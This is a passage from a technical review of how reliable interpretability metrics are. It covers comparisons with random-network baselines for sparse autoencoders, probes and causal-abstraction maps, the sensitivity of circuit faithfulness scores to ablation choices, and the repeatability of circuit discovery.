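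Researchers also cannot assume that different circuits are always equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique, but reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for those who do want a single explanation. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. They think it would help to require an explanation to cover every state of the network and to include a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

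## Comparison with random networks and random baselines

Researchers rarely know what mechanism a large model contains, but they can easily make a network with no learned mechanism by setting its weights at random. A score that reflects something networks learn should be lower for the random network than for the trained one. If the two scores are about the same, they probably depend on something else, such as the text, the architecture or the analysis itself.

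The random network serves as a null model, a network or procedure that lacks the property in question. This test is much easier than planting a circuit, because anyone can randomize a model of any size and rerun the same analysis.

### Origins

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls an interpretability analysis a "dead salmon" if it finds an explanation in a network known to contain no relevant mechanism.

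Adebayo and colleagues introduced a well-known check of this kind in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a picture, that supposedly matter most to the network's output. When the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones, some maps still looked plausible. A map that hardly changes after this replacement can't be a good guide to what the network learned.

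A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy might mean that the activations represent parts of speech, or only that the probe learned the task itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to separate these possibilities. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can only learn them by memorizing which word has which label. If a probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 90% on arbitrary labels, the 95% is weak evidence that the activations represent parts of speech.

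### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four altered versions:

| Version | What differs from the trained model |
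|---|---|
| Fully randomized | All weights are random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix |
| Randomized except embeddings | The same, but the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output keep their trained values |
| Initial | The weights are those the model had before training |
| Noise control | The weights are trained, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

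In the noise control, the model receives a different input each time the same word appears, so its activations carry no usable information about the text. The control's scores provide a baseline for metrics applied to activations without such information.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on several layers of each version and sampled 100 latents (items in the dictionary) from each autoencoder. A language model described each latent, then judged whether the tokens marked in each text were ones where the latent was active. The AUROC measures how well these judgments separated correct marks from incorrect ones, with 0.5 being chance.

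In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. A second scoring method gave similar results. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations with broadly similar accuracy for the trained and randomized versions, and often far less accurately for the noise control. The pattern persisted when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text and when they varied the dictionary size.

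The common metric "loss recovered" is meaningless for a random model, so it can't be used in this comparison. It measures how much of a model's predictive ability remains when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the model's activations, and a random model has no predictive ability to preserve.

Token entropy did separate trained models from randomized ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each distinct token in the texts that activated it most, then computed the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

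One latent from an untrained model responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. Another, from a randomized model, responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". By contrast, a latent from the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

Token entropy would be a poor measure of abstraction by itself. It was consistently high in the noise control, where latents responded to unrelated tokens. Unlike the control, the trained models had some latents with both high entropy and an accurate description. Researchers looking for evidence of abstract features should therefore consider the two scores together.

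The best defense of auto-interpretability scores is that random networks preserve real structure in the text. Suppose a layer's activations are x = Dz, where z is a list of feature values, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. In experiments with artificial data and word vectors, Heap and colleagues found signs that small random networks may even make their inputs sparser.

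On this view, "the word 'trainers'" is a correct description of the latent and deserves its high score. This seems right. The result counts against using the score as evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned to compute, but not against using it to measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active.

Another reply is that trained and random models sometimes score differently. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues' finding that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw relatively low scores for randomized versions of their smaller models, but the gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as the models grew.

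They suggest that chess differs from language because a rare word often carries a concept by itself, while a useful chess concept, such as a fork (one piece attacking two others), need not be rare. If so, a metric that passes the test on chess or on a tiny model could still fail on a large language model, and researchers would have to repeat the test in each new setting.

### Autoencoders with random parts

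Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each active latent adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns.
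- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change. The decoder and the activation thresholds still learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders in four ways. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. The auto-interpretability score tests each latent's description on 100 texts. Sparse probing tests how well the single best latent detects a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing tests whether swapping some latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

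These are the results for one type of autoencoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The auto-interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and about 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, in a single run.

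Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, which is too strong. They base this on the best baseline for each metric, but no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on all four metrics. Across their two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison had only three training runs per side, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that there was no difference.

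The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its directions have plenty of room to learn, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the permitted adjustments as vanishingly small. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even with the limit tightened to 0.95, the direction can reach a similarity of 0.31 to that feature. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

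The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could match them there by scoring barely higher than an edit that does nothing.

The sparse probing result for the frozen decoder is a bigger problem for the metric. Chance is 0.50, and the fully trained autoencoder scores 0.22 above it, while the one with frozen random directions scores 0.19 above it. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by luck. Picking the best latents can therefore produce false positives, as testing many voxels without correction did in the fMRI study of a dead salmon.

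The paper's strongest evidence is probably its experiment with artificial data, which used 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design recovered nearly all the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the first three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth 43%. Explained variance is therefore a poor measure of whether an autoencoder has found the true features, at least for data like these.

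The frozen baselines show how much of a score depends on what the autoencoder learned. They can't show whether it depends on what the language model learned, because they all received activations from a trained model, where even a random direction may detect a learned concept. Heap and colleagues' randomized models show how much the score depends on the language model's training.

### Alignment maps that do the network's work

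Causal abstraction tests an explanation more strictly because it uses interventions. Under this test, a network implements an algorithm if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose a model is given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and outputs "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task stores one variable, whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. In an interchange intervention, researchers replace the variable's value with its value from another prompt, in which the giver was named first, so the algorithm now outputs "Kristi". They make the corresponding swap inside the network and check whether it also outputs "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

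The network may spread the variable over many neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map. This is a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. Researchers swap those coordinates, reverse the map and run the rest of the network. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be linear.

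Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
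- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the map can do the computation itself. Each input produces distinct activations, so a powerful enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable and put it in the chosen coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can produce activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer. The network only needs to have distinct activations for each input and be able to produce each answer.

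The theorem does not cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally. On the task with names, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. On another task, deciding whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy on a small random network.

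In practice, Sutter and colleagues could not align every algorithm. One algorithm for the second task copies the first input before computing the answer, and its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, even in a trained network. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

A defender of causal abstraction could reply that these maps are overfitted. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data. The learned maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Testing a map on new names is therefore an easy way to catch one that has memorized its answers.

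High accuracy with a linear map is better evidence about the network than the same accuracy with an eight-layer map. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map approached perfect accuracy only after the model was fully trained, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

However, linear maps only partly solve the problem. They were sometimes more accurate on the task than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. There is also evidence that networks store some variables non-linearly, and a linear map could miss these. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and have no general answer to it. At a minimum, researchers could report the accuracy of the same kind of map on a random network, much as Hewitt and Liang compared a probe's accuracy on real and arbitrary labels.

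### Testing against many random networks

A single random network may score unusually high or low, so a fair comparison needs several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a standard significance test. Researchers generate B random networks, apply the entire method to each of them, and count how often a random network scores at least as high as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks scoring at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

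If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Repeating the entire method on each random network matters because a probe trained on the real network would do badly on a random one, which would make the real network look better than it should.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with random networks |
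|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Far better | The final layers are significantly better |

Probes can do well on a random network because its activations still depend on which words are present, and words like "awful" reveal a lot about a film review. The third test used random layers with trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. Much of the apparent "map of the world" was therefore present before the first layer.

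BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a test can miss a real difference. With 100 random networks, p can't be lower than 1/101, or 0.0099. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the usual Bonferroni correction needs p to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. The paper notes that 20 random networks are enough to reach 0.05, but that is only true of a single test.

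The paper argues that many of the proposed improvements to methods, such as limiting a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. This is its response to researchers who may feel that they need better methods rather than more statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which is sensible as long as researchers don't later present an exploratory score as evidence.

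### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes a different property, so the right choice depends on the claim:

| Null model | What it removes | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Everything learned | The score depends on training |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the layers learned | The layers add something to the embeddings |
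| One random block of layers | What that block learned | The block's training matters |
| Partly trained model | What later training added | The property increases late in training |
| Randomly rotated activations | Any special role of single neurons | The property belongs to neurons, not just to the layer |
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | The activations carry some information about the labels |

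A poorly chosen null can make a test uninformative. Rotating a layer's activations changes what each neuron responds to, but a linear probe can undo the rotation, so it would score about the same before and after, however much the network had learned. Rotation is a good null for the claim that individual neurons are selective, because it changes what the neurons respond to while preserving the information in the layer.

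Shuffled labels are often too weak a baseline. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) used them to test neurons in TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, on data from emergency patients. It measured how strongly each neuron's activations were associated with each diagnosis, and defined selectivity as one diagnosis's share of the neuron's total association. Fewer than 1% of neurons passed the test. The procedure corrects for the number of tests and keeps related diagnoses together when shuffling. But its null hypothesis is that activations and diagnoses are unrelated. A random network's activations also depend on the patient's data, so some of its neurons could pass too.

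Statistical significance doesn't make selectivity scores comparable across studies either. Suppose a neuron has an association of 0.20 with one diagnosis and 0.01 with every other. Its selectivity would be 0.47 across the study's 24 broad diagnostic categories and 0.05 across its 354 narrow ones. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller sets of diagnoses tend to give higher values.

A null model should also match the real network on properties that are irrelevant to the claim. Heap and colleagues tested networks with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and networks with the weights from before training. In their larger models, the total activation of the latents was closer to the trained model's in the first kind of network. They suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. A metric that responds to activation size could therefore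 distinguish a trained model from its initial version without detecting any learned structure.

Finally, the null must clearly lack the property being measured. The latent that responds to "trainers" in an untrained model is selective for that word. If "selectivity" means only a preference for some inputs, a random network can be highly selective, and a high score for it isn't an error. The random network is a suitable null only if the claim is that training produced the selectivity.

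### What a score above the null leaves open

Trained networks differ from random ones in many ways, and a score that tracks any of these differences can pass a comparison with a random network. Attention entropy, for example, would probably pass easily. An untrained transformer's heads typically spread their attention almost evenly, so their entropy is close to the maximum, while many trained heads have much lower entropy. This difference would show that training narrows attention, but it wouldn't show that narrow heads are specialized.

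Beating a null also doesn't rule out rival explanations like those for the XOR network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network's input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly, so all three have perfect faithfulness and would easily beat a circuit that contains neither. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, though the network uses both.

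A different intervention can settle this case. If researchers force A to be 1, the full network always outputs 1, as the circuit with both components predicts. The circuit with only B wrongly predicts that the output will still follow the input. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. In a large model, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will separate the competing explanations.

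For a metric named after a more specific property, a more demanding null would be a network that has learned just as much but lacks that property. For a specialization metric, the null could be a network with several functions planted in each head, compared with one that performs the same tasks equally well with one function per head.

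## How far scores repeat when the analysis is redone

A score can outperform every null model and still change when another team repeats the analysis. This noise limits the score's validity because it weakens the score's correlations with other measures. Under the classical formula, a score with a reliability of 0.25 should correlate at no more than 0.5 with any other measure, even a perfect measure of the construct. High reliability doesn't establish validity, though. An attention head's layer number is the same in every analysis, but it doesn't measure specialization.

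To find out how reliable a score is, researchers can change several things:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A new sample of sentences for the same task |
| Seed of the analysis | A different random choice of replacement activations |
| Ablation method | Averages instead of values from another prompt |
| Unit of analysis | Single connections instead of whole attention heads |
| Software | A different library for finding circuits |
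| Training run | The same architecture, trained again from another seed |

Most of these changes should make little difference to a score named after a property of the network. A new training run is an exception because it produces a different network, which may really have more or less of the property.

### A precedent from image classifiers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed reliability measures from psychology to test scores for saliency maps, which estimate how important each pixel is to an image classifier's output. One score measures how far the classifier's confidence falls as pixels are deleted, starting with those the map ranks as most important. If the map is good, confidence should fall quickly. Another version starts with the least important pixels, so confidence should fall slowly. A third score, "faithfulness", correlates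 each pixel's estimated importance with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

They applied these scores to four saliency methods and an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using the network at all. The test used one classifier and 10,000 small pictures. Treating each picture as a rater who ranks the methods, they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

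| Score | Alpha, all five | Alpha, without the edge detector |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first | 0.15 to 0.48 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.05 to 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.09 |

The ranges cover two ways of replacing a pixel and, for the deletion scores, different numbers of deleted pixels. Researchers often consider an alpha below 0.65 unreliable, and all of these values are well below that.

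The low alphas apply to single pictures, and the average deletion scores over all 10,000 had very narrow confidence intervals, so the alphas are mainly a reason not to use these scores to choose an explanation for one picture. But the averages depended on the replacement colour. When the most important pixels were deleted first, one method ranked highest with the average colour and another with a random colour. When the least important pixels were deleted first, the edge detector ranked highest, an error that adding more pictures would not correct, because its rank was more consistent across pictures than those of the real methods.

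Tomsett and colleagues claim that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later used similar reliability tests, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposed changes to the classifier's training to raise alpha. A higher alpha indicates more consistent rankings but doesn't show that they are correct.

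### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders raised the same question about circuits in language models. They identified six choices that anyone measuring faithfulness has to make:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads, neurons or dictionary items |
| What to ablate | Whole components, single edges, or complete paths from input to output |
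| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
| Positions | Every position in the text, or only some |
| Direction | Damaging a normal run, or repairing a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit itself, or everything outside it |

They looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Their main case was the best-known circuit in the field, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 for the "Mary and John" task. Its published faithfulness was 87%. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole components outside the circuit with averages, except at the positions where the circuit specified them. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and changed the procedure:

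- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score. With the circuit's own positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the model.
- Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
- Ignoring the specified positions lowered it.
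- Computing the averages from more prompts raised it.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.35/2.5, or 94%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 150%, which average 115%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and computing the percentages first gave substantially higher scores for their circuit.

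Scores for single prompts also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can therefore look faithful on average.

Two other published circuits, one for completing the documentation of Python functions and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays, were also sensitive to the procedure. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the sports circuit got 0% of answers right, where guessing among three sports would get 33%. This is weaker evidence against the circuit than it seems, because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement values pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers who found the circuit were also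 trying to locate where recall happens, not to find a complete circuit.

None of this refutes the published circuits, but it changes what their scores mean. Some of the choices have a right answer. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of edges at certain positions, the test should also ablate edges at specific positions. Other choices are between valid tests of different claims. Replacing activations with zero also removes the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with an average over similar prompts preserves it.

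For example, one compiled network computes the fraction of letters that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every text. Replacing the edge's value with one from another text changes nothing, which suggests the edge isn't needed, but replacing it with zero breaks the network. An earlier comparison counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but tested three discovery methods that rely on values from other texts, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues had all three methods score edges and used the definition of the correct circuit that matched the methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

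Differences between ablation methods count as measurement error only if the claim is meant to hold for all of them. For example, the claim that a circuit recovers 87% when average activations replace everything outside it can be reliable even if the broader claim that the circuit does the task is not.

### Finding the circuit again

Faithfulness scores a circuit that has already been found, but researchers can also repeat the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, much as a poll is an estimate from a sample of voters. All three researchers also worked on the study that counted the explanations of an XOR network.

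They first measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. An edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. With edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation, the variation was often larger than the average itself. The exact effects varied because an edge can matter more for some prompts than for others, not because of measurement error. Averaging over enough prompts would give a precise estimate with either method, but selecting a circuit also requires a cutoff, and a tiny change in an edge's average can move it across that cutoff.

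Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search with different data. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the "Mary and John" task, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a text like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges shared by both circuits divided by the number in either.

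| What changed | Jaccard, all tasks run | Jaccard, without subject–verb agreement | Wrong outputs, without subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled the existing prompts | 0.56 | 0.43 | 38% |
| Generated new prompts | 0.79 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrased the prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 15% |

An output counts as wrong here if it differs from the full model's. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. The study did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so only the columns that exclude that task are directly comparable.

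Resampling here means the bootstrap, which draws prompts from the existing set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It is meant to imitate collecting a new sample, so it is odd that generating new prompts changed the circuits much less. On the "Mary and John" task, for example, one Llama model's circuits gave the wrong output 66% of the time in the bootstrap experiment and 15% with new prompts. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. I would treat 0.56 as evidence that instability can be severe, not as an estimate of how unstable circuits usually are.

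Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight model–task combinations in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passed, with a perfect 1.00.

For the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, the study also varied the data, the way of combining scores across prompts, the ablation, the approximation and the rule for choosing edges, all at once. Across 330 circuits, only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible edges appeared, and half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of circuits. The study reports that seven edges appeared in over 80% of circuits, but in its list of frequencies only four edges are above 80% and seven are above 70%.

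These counts indicate that the searches were far from random, since they repeatedly selected the same 1.4% of edges, but also that most of the edges in any one circuit would be missing from many of the others. Because all the settings varied together, the counts can't show which setting contributed most to the differences between circuits. A generalizability analysis would need to vary each setting separately.

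Very different circuits could also perform similarly. In one Llama model, two combinations of settings produced Greater-Than circuits of 10 and 28 edges with only three edges in common. Their outputs differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively.

### Different edges, one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a June 2026 study by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, is the best available reply to these findings. It agrees that the edges vary but argues that this doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. The researchers found 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, using prompts with words from four frequency ranges and from a mixture of them. They ran the search three times for each range and for the mixture, with a fresh sample of words each time.

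In the largest model, circuits for different frequency ranges had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, while circuits for the same range had an index of only 0.39. Without the repeats, the 0.37 would have looked like good evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. In all five models, the gap between the two kinds of comparison was 0.03 or less, which was statistically significant but comparable in size to the variation between repeats.

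Despite these differences, a circuit found with one sample of words had 99% to 102% of its original accuracy on another sample from the same range. A likely explanation is that the model has redundant routes, like the small network in which two components each copied the input. A search that removes edges one at a time can delete one route without harm, but then has to keep the other. Slightly different prompts can change which route it keeps.

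The rankings of the unstable edges are consistent with this. On a separate measure of importance, 59% to 84% of the edges found for only one frequency range ranked below the cutoff for a circuit of that size. About 90% of such edges also appeared in only one of the three repeats.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that source-level evaluation, a common way of testing circuits, hides these differences. Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components, and the circuit includes only one of those ten edges. In edge-level evaluation, the other nine edges carry activations from a corrupted prompt, whereas in source-level evaluation all ten carry normal activations because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. A source-level score therefore includes the effects of edges that aren't in the circuit.

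Accuracy can depend heavily on whether a circuit is tested at edge level or source level. When the researchers kept only the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. The difference was smallest in the smallest model, at 0.22, and largest in the largest, where accuracy rose from 0.12 to about 0.97. These edges alone are clearly not a complete circuit in the largest model, but a source-level test would suggest that they are. A larger core, containing every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, did reproduce the circuits' performance.

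Ablating edges sometimes gives a higher score than ablating components, as Miller and colleagues found for the "Mary and John" circuit. They measured the logit difference, which can be larger in the circuit than in the full model. A component-level test leaves extra edges intact, and some of these may favour the wrong name and so lower the score. A test should ablate whichever the circuit specifies, edges or components.

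The reply is convincing for the copying task, and a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. But calling the circuits "one mechanism" is slightly too strong even for copying. The prompts that two circuits got right matched in only 78% to 93% of cases. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rarer-word circuits being larger, which is plausible, but it means that the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

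The reply also applies only to circuits that do the task, because two circuits that both fail at it are no evidence of a shared mechanism. The circuits in this study mostly did the task, because the researchers used ACDC, the slower method that tests each edge by ablation. When they tried a gradient-based method with the same number of edges, its circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Méloux and colleagues studied gradient-based methods, and many of their Llama circuits gave the wrong output most of the time.

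This suggests that scores based on what a circuit does will often be more reliable than scores based on which edges it contains. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in at least two. Edge counts also depend on the software, so anyone reporting them should name it. Miller and colleagues note that their library and the original ACDC code represent the same computation but give different edge counts for the same model, because their library leaves out some types of edge.

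### Rerunning other people's code

All of these studies assume that the original analysis can be repeated. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) tested this by rerunning the code of 30 interpretability projects. The researchers built an AI agent that checks whether the code runs, whether a fresh attempt gives the same results, and whether the conclusions follow. Human experts went through the same checklist.

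Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects and human researchers only ten, so this figure is not an estimate for published research. Failing was also easy, because a project failed a check if any one of three automated runs marked it as failing. One of the checks was for redundant code, on which the checking agent and the experts agreed in only 30% to 40% of cases. The human-written projects passed 78.9% of all checks, slightly more than the AI-written ones.

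One published project on removing concepts from language models had no code for two of its reported analyses, and another had a notebook file that wouldn't open. Four of the ten human-written projects failed the check for reporting error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results.

In one of the AI-generated projects, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 in evaluating a circuit, but the checking agent got 0.72 when it repeated the work. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, a limit that was not disclosed. Rerunning that code would presumably have given 0.66 again, so the agent exposed the problem only because it followed the written instructions instead. Bai and colleagues found that the human experts had missed it.

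### Telling noise from real differences

Suppose researchers train three networks that differ only in their random seeds, and find circuits of 20, 40 and 30 edges. The networks may really differ, or the edge count may be unreliable. One analysis of each network can't settle this, but repeating the analysis with fresh prompts can. Here are two invented outcomes that start with the same three numbers:

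| | First analysis | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unreliable score:** network A | 20 | 36 | 34 | 30 |
| Network B | 40 | 25 | 28 | 31 |
| Network C | 30 | 27 | 33 | 30 |
| **Real differences:** network A | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Network B | 40 | 39 | 41 | 40 |
| Network C | 30 | 31 | 29 | 30 |

A study of repeatability needs several networks and at least two analyses of each, so that researchers can compare the variation between networks with the variation between repeated analyses of the same network. They should also apply every ablation method to every network, because the method can affect which network scores higher. Network A might score higher than network B when ablated activations are replaced with their averages, but lower when they are replaced with zeros.

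A low score for variation between networks could also mean that the procedure can't detect real differences. Researchers can check for this by including a case where a difference certainly exists, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their small transformers trained on two rules. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule also didn't help with the other.

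Those small transformers also show why a valid score need not be stable across training runs. The researchers trained ten that differed only in their random seeds. Only seven learned both rules, and in one of those seven, ablation did not confirm that the rules relied on separate groups of components. A score for how separately a network handles the two rules should therefore be different for that network than for the other six.

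Repeated searches take a lot of computing time. Finding the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours. If a claim is about one trained model, that time is best used to repeat the analysis of that model. But if the claim is about an architecture or a training method, analyzing ten networks twice each would usually be more informative than analyzing two networks ten times each.

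## Whether different measures of selectivity and specialization agree

Two scores for specialization can both be perfectly repeatable and still disagree about which parts of a network are specialized. One score may be a poor measure, or "specialization" may refer to several properties that can occur separately. Agreement between scores is evidence of validity only if they are meant to measure the same construct, so researchers have to distinguish the constructs before comparing the scores.

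### Four properties with one name

Researchers call part of a network specialized for at least four reasons:

- **Selective response.** It responds more strongly to one kind of input than to others.
- **Narrow attention.** It is an attention head that draws on only a few positions.
- **Being needed for one task.** Ablating it harms one task much more than others.
- **Structural separation.** It has many internal connections and few connections to the rest of the network.

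Each of these can occur without another:

| Present | Absent | Case |
|---|---|---|
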